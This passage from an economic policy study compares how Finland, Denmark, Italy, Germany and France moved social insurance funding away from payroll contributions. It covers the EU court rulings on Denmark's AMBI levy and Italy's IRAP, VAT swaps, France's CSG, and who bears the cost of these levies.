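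Four Social Democrats and a Left Alliance member opposed the repeal in a dissent to *Sosiaali- ja terveysvaliokunnan mietintö 35/2009 vp* (2009), a report by the Finnish Parliament's Social Affairs and Health Committee. They said that firms were short of orders, so cheaper labour would do little to help, and that removing employers' social security contributions in parts of northern and eastern Finland had created no new jobs. They also feared that the basic pension would now have to compete with other spending in every budget.

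Later research on those regional cuts partly supports the government. *Firm-level payroll tax cuts may alleviate unemployment during economic downturns*, from the Finnish economic research institute VATT, describes a comparison of firms in the areas with lower contributions and similar firms in neighbouring municipalities. The economists concluded that the cuts had made firms more resilient in the recession. However, the regional cuts did not depend on depreciation, so the finding supports lowering labour costs in a recession rather than the argument about investment.

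The state took over the financing of national pensions and funded them in 2010 mainly by borrowing. From 2011 it planned to raise taxes on electricity, fuel oil, coal and natural gas by a net 750 million euros a year. Germany had similarly used energy taxes to support its pension scheme in 1999. Businesses in Finland would pay about 515 million euros of the increase and households 235 million, but the finance ministry had not worked out in detail which households would pay.

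The relief for payrolls was also partly temporary. The government agreed to a request from employers' organisations and unions to raise contributions for earnings-related pensions by 1.6 percentage points between 2011 and 2014. Finland thus kept payroll financing for pensions that were closely linked to contributions and paid for the basic pension from taxes.

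## Denmark and Italy: value-added levies that became law

Finnish employers paid their contribution on wages, regardless of how many machines they owned. Denmark and Italy went further and charged firms a levy on value added. Denmark did so from 1988 to 1991, to replace employers' payments to unemployment insurance and similar schemes. Italy has done so since 1998, mainly to fund health care. The European Court of Justice ruled the Danish levy illegal but upheld the Italian one, and the two judgments show what kind of value-added contribution an EU country may introduce.

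### Denmark charges sales instead of staff

In late 1987 Danish firms were becoming less competitive abroad, partly because labour costs had risen. The centre-right government did not want to devalue the krone or tighten taxes in the usual way. In his speech presenting the *Forslag til lov om arbejdsmarkedsbidrag*, the tax minister, Fogh Rasmussen (1987), proposed replacing several charges that employers paid for each worker with a labour market contribution, the *arbejdsmarkedsbidrag* or AMBI.

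The old charges were fixed sums per employee rather than percentages of the wage. In 1988 they would have come to 5,838 kroner for every full-time employee after the first. They funded unemployment insurance, training, apprenticeships, early retirement pensions and a fund that guaranteed employees' wages. The government also compensated employers for supplementary pensions and accident insurance, and cut the employers' sick pay period from five weeks to one. The package was worth about 10,300 kroner per full-time employee, according to the European Court of Justice's *Lady & Kid A/S and Others v Skatteministeriet* (2011).

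AMBI took 2.5 per cent of the base that firms already reported for VAT, which is taxable sales minus purchases. It therefore did not tax exports or investment, as the minister pointed out in the same speech in the parliamentary record, Folketingstidende (1987). Firms outside the VAT system, many of them in finance, mostly paid the same rate on 1.9 times their wage bill, or 4.75 per cent of wages.

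At 2.5 per cent, a firm owed 10,300 kroner on a base of 412,000. Roughly, firms with a smaller base per full-time employee gained from the change and firms with a larger one lost. Exporters with many workers gained the most.

Social democrats had proposed the value-added contribution in West Germany and Austria, and employers had fought it. In Denmark, a centre-right government proposed the levy, and both the union federation and the employers' association agreed to it. Employers had good reason to agree, since the state was giving up about 12.5 billion kroner a year and getting back only 9.5 billion, which left businesses about 3 billion better off.

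Parliament passed the law on 18 December 1987, nine days after the minister presented it. Folketingstidende records 106 votes to 28, with the Social Democrats joining the government parties. The Socialist People's Party, on the left, voted against. Its spokesman Aage Frandsen accepted value added as the base for a levy in principle, but called the plan a gift to employers that might pay for bigger company cars.

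The government expected AMBI and a separate package to help exporters to create 50,000 to 70,000 jobs within three or four years. Frandsen thought even 30,000 to 35,000 was optimistic. The Social Democrat Mogens Lykketoft supported the law but warned that unemployment would still rise in 1988 and 1989.

Lykketoft also worried about avoidance, according to the record of the first reading in Folketingstidende. Firms with a base below 200,000 kroner paid nothing, while a firm just above it owed 5,000 kroner, so he expected some owners to split their businesses in two. An allowance for every firm would have removed the jump, much as it would have in Finland, but it would have cost another billion kroner. He also said some importers had told a newspaper about loopholes they had found in the plan, and he thanked them for pointing these out so early.

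### Why importers went to court

Suppose a Danish manufacturer buys parts from Danish suppliers for 100 and sells loudspeakers to a shop for 140. Firms earlier in the chain have already paid 2.50 in AMBI, and the manufacturer pays 1.00 on the difference of 40, for a total of 3.50. An importer who buys the same loudspeakers abroad for 100 and sells them for 140 pays the full 3.50 itself, because firms could not deduct imports. If the manufacturer exports its loudspeakers, it has no taxable sales and the customs authorities refund the 2.50 on its parts.

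Two importers sued for refunds. Dansk Denkavit bought animal feed in the Netherlands for resale in Denmark, and Poulsen Trading did the same with loudspeakers. Dansk Denkavit paid 811,470 kroner for 1988 and 1989, or about 406,000 a year. By the figures above, it would have needed about 39 full-time employees to save that much a year in old charges.

They relied on Article 33 of the Sixth VAT Directive, which forbade member states to levy other turnover taxes. The same rule is now in Article 401 of the VAT Directive, as VATupdate's *Flashback on ECJ cases C-200/90 (Dansk Denkavit and Poulsen Trading)* notes. It protects the common VAT system, which replaced a variety of national sales taxes that distorted trade. To decide whether a levy breaks the rule, the Court compares it with four features of VAT:

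1. VAT applies generally to transactions in goods and services.
2. It is proportional to the price.
3. Firms pay it at every stage of production and distribution, including retail.
4. Each firm deducts the tax from earlier stages, so that it pays only on the value it adds, and the final burden falls on the consumer.

A levy is illegal if it has all four features, even if it differs from VAT in other ways, and lawful if it lacks any one of them.

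In *Dansk Denkavit ApS and P. Poulsen Trading ApS* (1992), case C-200/90, the European Court of Justice found that Denmark's AMBI levy resembled VAT in all essential respects. Denmark had pointed to three differences: AMBI also covered firms outside the VAT system, firms did not pay it at the border, and it did not appear on invoices. The Court did not think any of these changed the nature of the levy.

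### Denmark raises VAT

Denmark had already abolished AMBI when the Court gave its judgment on 31 March 1992. The European Commission had raised the legal problem with Denmark in January 1988, a few weeks after the levy began, and sued in September 1991. Two months later the Danish government proposed replacing AMBI with a rise in VAT from 22 to 25 per cent, which took effect on 1 January 1992. The government still maintained that AMBI was legal but said it wanted to end the uncertainty.

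The government had considered a VAT rise in 1987 but decided against it because of how quickly it would affect prices. According to Folketingstidende's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om arbejdsmarkedsbidrag* (1991), shops raise prices as soon as VAT rises, but savings on labour costs lower prices only after a delay. The government expected firms to pass on AMBI at about the same speed as those savings, so consumers would not notice a jump in prices. By 1991 firms were used to AMBI and treated it like VAT, so there was no longer any reason to keep the two separate.

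The bill shows that AMBI and 22 per cent VAT together added almost the same amount to a price as 25 per cent VAT alone. AMBI was 2.5 per cent of the price including the levy, but firms had months to pay it, which reduced the effective rate to 2.39 per cent. A good that cost 100 before either tax therefore cost 100 ÷ 0.9761 = 102.45 with AMBI, and 124.99 after 22 per cent VAT was added. With 25 per cent VAT and no AMBI, it cost 125.

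AMBI would have raised about 9.8 billion kroner in 1992. The government estimated that the VAT rise brought in 8.4 billion of this. A payroll levy on firms outside the VAT system brought in 1.7 billion, so banks and similar firms kept paying a charge on wages. Smaller items made up the difference. The anti-tax Progress Party, which said it had called AMBI illegal in 1987, joked in Folketingstidende (1991) that the government would soon try again under a name like "bambi".

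### Nineteen years of refund claims

The VAT rise dealt with future revenue but left open whether firms could reclaim the four years of AMBI they had already paid. Denmark asked the Court to limit the judgment to later payments. It put the amount already paid at about 7 billion ECU (the European currency unit of the time), or 4 per cent of state revenue in the period, and said that claims from even some of the 150,000 to 200,000 payers would overwhelm its courts. The 7 billion ECU estimate looks high, because yields of 9.5 to 9.8 billion kroner a year add up to only about 5 billion ECU over four years. The Court refused Denmark's request, partly because of the Commission's early warning.

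Denmark then made refunds hard to obtain. Firms had to prove that they had not passed AMBI on in their prices, and by April 1996 the state had repaid only about 9.6 million ECU, as European Voice (1996) reported. The Commission objected to placing the burden of proof on firms.

Danish officials' last major argument was that a firm which had saved 10,300 kroner per employee from the abolition of the charges AMBI replaced had not really lost by paying AMBI. In 2011 the Court rejected this too. A state may refuse a refund only if the firm passed the illegal tax directly on to its customers, and savings from other abolished charges do not count. This is a serious risk for any government that replaces one contribution with another, since it may have to repay the new levy without being able to collect the old one.

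### Italy's IRAP

Italy introduced its regional tax on productive activities, IRAP (*imposta regionale sulle attività produttive*), by a decree of 15 December 1997. IRAP replaced health care contributions, a local income tax, a tax on companies' net assets and some smaller charges. The revenue went to the regions, which run the health service. The case for a wider base was strongest for health care contributions, because the care people receive hardly depends on what they have paid in.

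Companies calculate IRAP from the profit and loss account. They start with the value of production and subtract materials, outside services, rent and depreciation. They could not originally subtract wages, and they cannot subtract interest, which comes further down the account. For an ordinary company the base was therefore close to net value added, as in this invented example:

| | Million euros |
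|---|---|
| Value of production | 1,000 |
| Materials, services and rent | −500 |
| Depreciation | −100 |
| **IRAP base** | **400** |
| of which wages | 300 |
| of which interest | 40 |
| of which profit | 60 |

The basic rate was 4.25 per cent, and regions could vary it by a percentage point. (The English text of the Court's judgment gives 4.5 per cent, but the Court's press release gives 4.25.) The company in the example would have owed 17 million euros, more than a quarter of its profit. If its sales had fallen by 100 million while its costs stayed the same, it would have lost 40 million and still owed 12.75 million. This made IRAP particularly hard on small companies in bad years, and French governments later made the same complaint about the CVAE.

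IRAP's treatment of interest was its more original feature. If two companies each earn 100 before interest, and one has no debt while the other pays 60 in interest, a profit tax applies to 100 in the first and 40 in the second, which gives firms a reason to borrow. IRAP applies to 100 in both. Companies that relied on their own capital also gained from the end of the tax on net assets, while heavily indebted companies tended to lose.

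In *Corporate Taxation in Italy*, the economists Bordignon, Giannini and Panteghini found that the 1998 tax reform, which included IRAP, had removed the differences in how debt and equity were taxed, and in how different kinds of asset were taxed. In *Reforming Business Taxation* (2001), they described the reform as a compromise between lowering the average tax on profits and reducing the distortions that such taxes cause. Their findings rest on tax rates calculated from the rules, so they show that the incentive to borrow had shrunk, but not whether firms borrowed less, invested more or hired more workers.

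The base also offers some protection against profit shifting. A multinational can reduce its taxable profit by having its Italian company pay interest to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, but this does not reduce its IRAP. It can still reduce its IRAP by having the Italian company overpay that subsidiary for services, because services are deductible.

### Why the Court upheld IRAP

The cooperative bank Banca Popolare di Cremona sought a refund of its IRAP for 1998 and 1999, arguing that IRAP was a second VAT. The Italian tax court that heard the case found some merit in this argument, reasoning that IRAP applied to nearly all business at every stage of production and distribution, and that the amounts paid across those stages added up to the IRAP rate times the final price.

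Two Advocates General, independent advisers who propose to the judges how to decide a case, agreed with the bank. The first, Jacobs (2005), concluded in *Conclusioni dell'avvocato generale Jacobs* that EU law prohibited a tax like IRAP. By June some taxpayers were threatening to withhold that month's payments, and the research office of the Italian tax agency, the Agenzia delle Entrate, complained that the government was changing IRAP in an emotional reaction to the case. The Court reopened the hearing, and fourteen other governments, including those of Germany, Austria, France, Finland and Denmark, submitted observations.

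Christine Stix-Hackl, who took over the case when Jacobs left the Court, agreed in March 2006 that IRAP was illegal, but only if the ratio between what firms paid in IRAP and in VAT was roughly constant across a representative sample, which the Italian court would have to check. She and Jacobs both wanted to spare Italy the refund problem Denmark had faced. According to the European Court of Justice's *Advocate General Stix-Hackl concludes that the Sixth VAT Directive precludes a tax* (2006), the Italian government put possible refunds at 120 billion euros, and the Commission had assured it beforehand that IRAP was compatible with EU law. Stix-Hackl proposed that the ruling apply only from the end of the year, except for people who had sued before Jacobs gave his opinion.

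The judges did not follow either of them. In the European Court of Justice's *Banca popolare di Cremona Soc. coop. arl v Agenzia Entrate Ufficio Cremona* (2006), case C-475/03, they upheld IRAP on 3 October because it lacked the second and fourth features of VAT:

| Feature of VAT | AMBI, 1992 | IRAP, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies generally | Yes | Not decisive |
| Proportional to price | Yes, a percentage of sales minus purchases | No, a percentage of a result in the yearly accounts |
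| Paid at every stage | Yes | Not decisive |
| Earlier tax deducted, consumer bears the burden | Yes | No, some firms cannot pass it on |

On the second feature, the Court noted that the base included depreciation and changes in stocks, which are not directly connected to any particular sale. A firm that sells nothing for a month but fills its warehouse charges no VAT, but its production still counts towards IRAP.

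On the fourth, the Court gave three reasons why IRAP would not reach consumers the way VAT does. A firm cannot tell exactly how much IRAP its suppliers' prices contain. If it raises its price to recover IRAP, it owes IRAP on the increase. And some firms cannot raise their prices enough to recover it all.

The first two reasons would have applied to AMBI as well, since AMBI did not appear on invoices either and Danish firms also paid it on a price that included it. The two levies differed in that AMBI used the VAT base, Denmark collected it in parallel with VAT, and the Danish government had said it expected consumers to pay it. The Court mentioned all three differences when it explained why its earlier judgment did not apply.

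Schratzenstaller and colleagues call the IRAP judgment controversial and regard this kind of argument as rather formal. They think the economic difference is more important. Firms can easily pass on VAT because foreign competitors selling in the country pay it too, whereas those competitors do not pay a levy on domestic production. That difference would have been a better reason for upholding IRAP, but it would not have justified upholding AMBI, which exempted exports and taxed imports just as VAT does.

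### What a lawful value-added contribution looks like

A government that wants to limit the risk of conflict with both judgments should calculate the levy once a year from company accounts rather than from the sales and purchases in VAT returns. VAT lets firms deduct the whole cost of a machine when they buy it. The levy should instead spread the deduction over the machine's life, as in Italy, or allow no deduction at all, which would make the base gross. The Court did not rule on a gross base in these cases, but it is even further from VAT than IRAP's base is.

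The stated purpose of a levy also matters. The Danish government promised that consumers would pay its levy. Ministers who want a levy on firms should present it as one. The levy should also apply to what firms produce in the country, including exports. The Court did not make this a condition, but exempting exports means tracking where each sale goes, which makes the levy more like VAT.

Italian companies calculate IRAP by subtracting costs from production, and the Court accepted the tax. The additive method, which some Austrian economists had recommended to avoid trouble with EU law, is therefore unnecessary.

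These limits narrow a government's choices. Denmark wanted a charge that shoppers would bear and that spared exporters and new machinery. A country with those aims can raise VAT instead. A separate levy on value added is lawful when it falls on production, including exports and the return on capital, but that is what employers dislike about it.

### Italy takes wages back out

Employers' main objection to IRAP was that they paid it on wages. From 2007 Italian governments let companies deduct social contributions and a fixed amount for each permanent employee, and they later lowered the basic rate to 3.9 per cent. From 2015 companies could deduct the entire cost of permanent employees. The effect on the base follows from the definition:

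net value added = wages + profit + interest

net value added − wages = profit + interest

Applied to the company in the example, with permanent staff earning 240 of its 300 million euros in wages, the change looks like this:

| Wages the company can deduct | Base (million euros) | IRAP at 3.9% (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 15.6 |
| Permanent staff | 160 | 6.2 |
| All staff | 100 | 3.9 |

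In the last row, the levy on value added has become a small corporation tax that does not allow companies to deduct interest. This is close to what de Boissieu and Guesnerie had expected of a net levy in France.

Automation can also raise the revenue from the narrower base while lowering it from the original one. Suppose the company replaces 100 million euros of permanent staff's wages with machines that add 60 million in depreciation, and keeps the other 40 million as profit. IRAP without any deduction for wages falls from 15.6 to 13.3 million, because the company deducts the depreciation from the base. IRAP with a deduction for all wages rises from 3.9 to 5.5 million. The version with the deduction is therefore closer to the popular idea of a machine tax, but it still raises less than half as much as the original.

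The 2015 cut was smaller than in the example because companies were already deducting part of their wages. According to *Il carico fiscale sulle imprese* (2016), by the national statistics office, Istat, the cut benefited 323,980 companies (41 per cent of the total) and reduced companies' IRAP by about 35 per cent. Higher corporation tax offset some of this saving, because companies had been able to deduct the IRAP on their labour costs from their taxable profits. In a newspaper simulation in Blitz Quotidiano's *Irap*, a firm with 15 employees paid 5,250 euros instead of about 16,000.

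Wages of most temporary staff stayed in the base, so IRAP now gave firms a reason to prefer permanent contracts. In the same year, the government also offered relief from social contributions for new permanent employees. With both measures, a new permanent employee earning 26,000 euros cost about 8,000 euros a year less than a temporary one. Most of that difference came from the relief, since IRAP at 3.9 per cent of that pay is only about 1,000 euros.

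IRAP's treatment of self-employed people also caused disputes. The tax applied to anyone with an independently run business, and Italian courts spent years deciding whether this included professionals who worked alone. Parliament settled the question by exempting sole traders and individual professionals from 2022.

Companies still pay IRAP, which replaced payroll contributions in 1998, in 2026. Chambers' *Corporate Tax 2026* (2026) gives the basic rate as 3.9 per cent, varying by region and industry, on top of 24 per cent corporation tax. Public bodies also pay IRAP, but because they have no profit to tax, they calculate it on their wage bill, which makes it a payroll tax for them.

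## Germany and France: moving contributions to VAT and general income levies

Like Denmark, Germany and France have moved part of the cost of social insurance from payrolls to broader taxes. Germany raised VAT in 2007 and used some of the money to lower unemployment contributions. France replaced employees' health contributions with a levy on household income, and its politicians have argued about social VAT for twenty years.

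### The German swap of 2007

In the 2005 German election campaign, the Christian Democrats proposed raising VAT by two percentage points, and the SPD opposed any increase. The two parties then formed a coalition and agreed to raise it by three points. The standard rate rose from 16 to 19 per cent on 1 January 2007, while the reduced rate, which applies to most food, stayed at 7 per cent. Unemployment contributions, which employers and employees share equally, fell from 6.5 to 4.2 per cent of wages.

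Less than half of the new revenue funded the cut in unemployment contributions. According to the Bundesbank's *Price and volume effects of VAT increase on 1 January 2007* (2008), VAT and insurance tax, which rose at the same time, brought in 24.5 billion euros more in 2007 than in 2006, partly because the economy was growing. The government tied a new subsidy for the employment agency to the yield of about one point of VAT, or some 6.5 billion euros. One percentage point of unemployment contributions was worth almost 8 billion euros, so the subsidy covered less than one point of the 2.3-point cut. The agency could afford the rest mainly because lower unemployment had left it with a surplus.

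The other two percentage points of the VAT increase helped to balance the budget after Germany had broken the EU's deficit limit for years. Klinger (2007), in *Haushalt konsolidieren oder Sozialbeiträge senken*, described this as a conflict of aims, because money used to reduce the deficit could not also make labour cheaper.

Other contributions rose at the same time. The pension contribution went up by 0.4 points to 19.9 per cent, which the trade union federation DGB supported because it would avoid a larger rise later. Together, the two changes saved employers just under one per cent of gross wages, and higher health contributions reduced that saving.

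### How much of the tax reached shop prices

If every firm had passed on the full VAT increase, prices of goods taxed at the standard rate would have risen by 2.6 per cent (119 ÷ 116 ≈ 1.026). The harmonised consumer price index would have risen by about 1.6 per cent, because food, rents and other exempt or reduced-rate items make up much of household spending.

The Bundesbank compared actual prices with a forecast based on earlier trends and concluded that firms had passed on most of the tax increase by the end of 2007. Just under 30 per cent of the effect came in 2006, before the tax rose, and another third at the beginning of 2007.

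Few firms just added the tax increase to their prices. Nearly two fifths of the men's hairdressers in the price survey charged more in January 2007, but only about one in twenty raised the price by exactly the amount of the tax increase on the day it took effect. A third kept the same price from April 2006 to December 2007. Among those that raised prices, the most common rise was 4.9 per cent, almost twice what was needed to cover the tax increase. According to the Bundesbank, changing a price costs money, so firms wait and then make up for several cost increases at once.

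In *Who Carries the Burden of the Value-Added Tax*, Sultan (2020) used French prices for the same kinds of goods to estimate what would have happened in Germany without the tax. She also looked at 1998, when Germany raised VAT by one point without cutting contributions.

| | 2007 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| VAT rate | 16% to 19% | 15% to 16% |
| Price rise if firms passed on all of it | 2.6% | 0.9% |
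| Estimated average price rise | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 95% confidence interval | −3.5% to 6.4% | −1.5% to 4.4% |
| Estimated change for services and repairs | −1.6% | 0.5% |

Sultan's quarterly estimates for 2007 are slightly higher, at about 1.5 per cent, which would mean firms passed on around 60 per cent of the tax. She reads the contrast with 1998 as a sign that lower contributions helped firms hold prices down in 2007, especially in services, where wages are a large part of costs. Supporters of such a swap hope for this effect, but neither average differs significantly from zero, and German and French repair prices were already diverging before 2007.

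The Bundesbank predicted German prices from their own past. Using French prices instead avoids this but makes the estimate much less precise. Sultan cites an average pass-through of 79 per cent for changes to standard VAT rates across the EU. German consumers therefore seem likely to have paid most of the 2007 increase, though perhaps not all of it.

### Growth and jobs after the German swap

Households bought early to avoid the VAT rise. New car registrations by private buyers were about 25 per cent higher in the last quarter of 2006 than in the third. Spending then fell, and the Bundesbank estimates that the rise reduced private consumption growth in 2007 by about 1¼ percentage points. Adding up the separate effects suggests that GDP growth was half a percentage point lower, but the Bundesbank thinks this overstates the damage because carmakers and other firms exported more when German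 customers bought less.

Forecasts made before the decision had predicted much worse effects from a VAT rise on its own. *Nur bei gleichzeitiger Entlastung*, from the employer-funded institute IW, predicted that raising the standard rate to 20 per cent and the reduced rate to 8.75 per cent without cutting other charges would lower GDP by 1.5 per cent and eliminate almost 500,000 jobs by 2007. It recommended a smaller increase combined with lower contributions and direct taxes.

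Employment grew in 2007, but that shows little about the swap, because the world economy was booming and Germany had recently reformed its unemployment benefits. *German labor market and fiscal reforms 1999–2008* (Gadatsch, Stähler and Weigert, 2016) simulated the whole set of reforms with a model of two countries sharing a currency. It found clear gains in German GDP and employment but only a minor effect on the current account. Because these results cover much more than the VAT swap, the swap's own effect on jobs remains uncertain. It was probably small, since employers' costs fell by less than one per cent.

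### Why the swap works like a devaluation

A country with its own currency can make its exports cheaper by letting the exchange rate fall. Euro members can't do this alone, but they can imitate it by lowering social contributions and raising VAT. The German labour market institute IAB (2004) explained that lower contributions reduce exporters' labour costs, while higher VAT does not affect them. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft's *Was bringt eine Senkung der Lohnnebenkosten* (2024) calls this a "fiscal devaluation" and concedes that it has some economic appeal at first sight.

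Suppose a good costs a firm 100 to make, including 20 in employer contributions, and VAT is 20 per cent. The government cuts the contributions from 20 to 16 and raises VAT to 25 per cent, and the firm passes on its whole saving.

| | Before | After the swap | Once wages and profits catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages (index) | 100 | 100 | 104.2 |
| Home-made good, sold abroad | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Home-made good, in local shops | 120 | 120 | 125 |
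| Imported good, in local shops | 120 | 125 | 125 |

After the swap, exports are 4 per cent cheaper and imports about 4 per cent more expensive, as if the currency had lost 4 per cent of its value. Domestic goods cost the same in local shops because the lower contribution offsets the higher VAT.

This gain comes at the expense of workers, whose wages buy fewer imports. If a quarter of their spending goes on imported goods, their purchasing power falls by about one per cent. Suppose they then negotiate higher pay to make up for the loss, and owners also restore the purchasing power of their profits. Domestic goods become more expensive, which leads to further pay claims. The process ends only when wages and profits are 4.2 per cent higher, at which point the exported good costs 100 again.

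In France, the minimum wage and basic pensions follow consumer prices by law, so a rise in VAT soon raises both. This indexation speeds up the wage increases that reduce the job gain from replacing payroll contributions with VAT. In Malinvaud's French model, higher wages removed half of that gain. The effect of spreading the cost over more people can last, since pensioners and people living off savings pay VAT but no payroll contributions. If the government compensates them for higher prices, most of this effect disappears too.

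The argument also depends on whose contributions the government cuts. A cut in employees' contributions raises take-home pay but leaves the firm's costs at 100, so exports do not become cheaper unless employers respond by holding down gross pay.

### France's levy on household income

In 1990 Michel Rocard's Socialist government in France proposed the CSG (*contribution sociale généralisée*), a levy on nearly all household income, including pensions and income from capital. The government survived the resulting vote of no confidence by five votes, and the levy began in February 1991. Later governments of both left and right used it to replace employees' contributions.

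| Year | CSG on wages | What employees stopped paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.1% | About 1 point of pension contributions |
| 1993 | 2.4% | Nothing |
| 1997 | 3.4% | 1.3 points of health contributions |
| 1998 | 7.5% | 4.75 points of health contributions |
| 2018 | 9.2% | The last 0.75 points for health and 2.4 points for unemployment insurance |

In 1998 a CSG increase of 4.1 points funded a contribution cut of 4.75 points, because pensioners and investors also paid the higher rate. Employees gained more in 2018, when the government abolished 3.15 points of contributions and raised the CSG by 1.7 points. Many pensioners paid the increase but got no cut. After the yellow vest protests in late 2018, the government reversed the increase for pensioners with modest incomes.

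The 2018 change also weakened the link between contributions and unemployment benefit. The benefit still depends on a person's past wage, but most employees no longer pay a contribution for it.

In 2026 the CSG takes 9.2 per cent of wages and up to 8.3 per cent of pensions. The rate on dividends, interest and gains on shares rose to 10.6 per cent that year, while the rate on rents and life insurance stayed at 9.2 per cent. The levy raises roughly 150 billion euros a year, only about a tenth of it from capital income.

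Capital would have borne a much larger share of the value-added contribution that France rejected, even on a net base. The CSG applies only to capital income that people living in France receive, so it misses profits that companies keep or pay to foreign shareholders. It also exempts some popular savings accounts. If a company replaces workers with a machine and keeps their wages as profit, the CSG may collect nothing on that profit for years.

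Because France earmarked these levies for social security, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that it could not charge them on the capital income of people insured in another member state.

### French social VAT, passed and repealed in 2012

Officials studied social VAT in 2006 alongside the value-added contribution, and Nicolas Sarkozy included social VAT in his 2007 presidential programme. The left attacked it during the parliamentary elections that followed, and the new government dropped it, according to the legal newspaper JSS in *La TVA sociale de nouveau sur la table* (2026).

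Sarkozy returned to the idea of moving contributions to VAT at the end of his term. In early 2012 parliament voted to cut employers' family contributions by about 13 billion euros and to raise VAT from 19.6 to 21.2 per cent from October. The law also raised social levies on capital income by two percentage points. François Hollande won the presidency in May, and that summer his majority repealed the VAT rise and the contribution cut before either took effect, but kept the higher levies on capital income.

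From 2013 Hollande's government did something similar through a tax credit for companies, based on their wage bill. It paid for part of this by raising VAT to 20 per cent in 2014. In 2019 his successor, Emmanuel Macron, replaced the credit with a permanent cut in contributions and compensated social security with a larger share of VAT revenue.

In Medef's *Patrick Martin sur BFM Business*, the head of the employers' federation says social VAT already exists, with VAT supplying about 50 billion euros. But a Sénat report on the 2026 social security budget attributed weaker revenue growth to an overestimate of VAT.

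Contributions now provide 56 per cent of French social security funding, according to JSS. Medef says that about 80 per cent still comes from work, presumably because it also counts the CSG on wages.

### Social VAT returns

Members of the Assemblée nationale proposed another VAT swap in an amendment to the 2026 social security budget. They pointed out that 17 of the 27 EU countries had a standard rate above France's 20 per cent.

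The most detailed recent plan is Medef's *Réforme du financement de la Sécurité sociale* (2026). The employers' federation argues that robots could reduce labour's share of the economy and so weaken the contribution base. Supporters of the machine tax used the same argument against employers in the 1980s, but Medef concludes that consumers and pensioners should pay more.

| What Medef would cut | Billion euros | How it would pay for this | Billion euros |
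|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' contributions | 60 | Less relief for employers and higher income and company tax receipts | 35.3 |
| Employees' contributions | 10 | VAT at 22.3% | 19 |
| | | Higher employer pension contributions | 10 |
| | | Higher taxes on better-off pensioners | 6 |

The headline cut of 60 billion overstates employers' gain, because they would lose about 30 billion in existing relief and pay 10 billion more towards pensions. Medef estimates their net gain at 16 billion after higher company tax. It predicts 210,000 extra jobs after five years. After ten years, it predicts 260,000 extra jobs, GDP 0.7 per cent higher and a trade balance better by 0.3 per cent of GDP.

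These figures look optimistic. Medef expects almost four times as many jobs from 2.3 points of VAT as Malinvaud did from 2 points. It also expects the gains to keep growing after five years, although by then wages would have had time to catch up with prices. Medef doesn't explain in the brochure what it assumes about wages.

The presidential campaign has made the idea prominent again. Hollande, who repealed social VAT in 2012, now supports a version of it. His book of September 2026 proposes raising VAT to 24 per cent to pay for a 10 per cent rise in net wages (Chauvin 2026, *TVA sociale*). He would raise the rate by one point a year and cut employees' contributions, so his plan is aimed at take-home pay rather than exports.

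*Salaires* (Louanchi, 2026) reports that Hollande promises 200 euros more a month. On Medef's figures, four points of VAT would raise about 33 billion euros a year, enough to give that amount to about 14 million people. France has around 27 million employees, so Hollande would need more money or would have to leave many of them out.

RTL's *Le sujet est "hautement inflammable"* (2026) also lists the former finance minister Bruno Le Maire among the supporters. The labour minister said at Medef's summer meeting that he was "not against" the idea, according to Boursorama's *TVA sociale* (2026). Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister and presidential candidate, told the same meeting that the whole population, not only those who work, should help pay for social protection.

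On the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon and the Socialist leader Olivier Faure denounced Hollande's proposal. The economist Mathilde Viennot told JSS that a tax swap changes the source of social security's revenue without increasing it. In *Brut vs net*, Daunique (2026) argues that a swap won't be enough unless France also reconsiders its social spending.

Another economist, Clément Carbonnier, calls the term "social VAT" political marketing for a further cut in labour costs. He says that all evaluations find France's existing contribution relief ineffective at raising employment, but several studies found substantial job gains from the relief for low-paid workers in the 1990s. The evidence for relief on higher wages is much weaker.

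### Who pays more under VAT

In 2003 the poorest quarter of German households spent 34 per cent of their income on the standard-rate goods and services in Sultan's study, while the richest quarter spent 28 per cent. If firms had passed on the whole of the 2007 VAT increase, it would have cost the poorest quarter about 0.9 per cent of their income and the richest about 0.7 per cent. The gap is modest on average but much larger for some products. Both groups spent about 69 euros on tobacco every three months, which was 1.7 per cent of income for the poorest quarter and 0.4 per cent for the richest.

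German unions also objected to how the 2007 package divided the burden between households and firms. IG Metall (2006) cited calculations by the research institute DIW that the package would eventually leave households 11.6 billion euros a year worse off, after counting lower contributions, and firms 1 billion better off.

Medef replies that the burden of VAT varies little between the second and ninth tenths of the income distribution. That range excludes the poorest and richest tenths, where one would expect the largest differences. Medef also argues that VAT looks fairer over a lifetime, because savers pay the tax when they eventually spend their money, and that the benefits VAT funds help the poor.

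Medef estimates in a brochure that its proposed VAT rise would cost a minimum-wage worker 10 to 15 euros a month, while lower contributions would raise net pay by 32 euros a month. Elsewhere in the brochure, it gives the gain in net pay as 300 euros a year, or 25 a month. The worker comes out ahead on either figure, but an unemployed person would pay the higher VAT and, with no wage, would save nothing on contributions.

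Supporters consider it an advantage that VAT reaches people whom payroll contributions miss. Someone with 120,000 euros in savings can buy goods worth 100,000 before tax when VAT is 20 per cent, but only about 96,800 when it is 24 per cent. A wealthy person can postpone this loss by not spending the money, or avoid it by spending abroad. VAT also applies to imports, including AI services that households buy from foreign companies.

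Pensioners are the hardest group for a government to deal with. Unless pensions rise with VAT, poor pensioners lose along with rich ones, but raising pensions uses part of the new revenue and leaves less for cutting contributions.

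## Who bears the cost when the base changes

Supporters of the value-added contribution wanted the owners of capital to pay more towards social insurance. But a company that owes more can try to recover the money by raising prices, holding down pay or investing elsewhere. The economists who modelled these levies had to make assumptions about how firms would react, and studies of actual tax changes now make it possible to check some of them.

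### How a levy on capital reaches workers

Suppose investors can earn 5 per cent abroad, and a small country starts taking a tenth of the return on capital used there. A factory that earned its owners 5 per cent now earns them 4.5. They won't close it, because they have already paid for the building and the machines, so at first they bear the levy. But when a machine wears out, they will replace it only if the new one earns about 5.6 per cent before the levy (5 ÷ 0.9). Over the years, workers have less equipment, produce less per hour and earn less. Once capital is scarce enough to earn 5.6 per cent, the owners again get 5 per cent after the levy, and workers bear all of it.

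Owners bear more of a tax on capital when they can't move the capital elsewhere, as with a hydroelectric dam or a building plot in Vienna. They also bear more of a tax on monopoly profits, because a company that already charges the most profitable price has no reason to change it when its profit is taxed.

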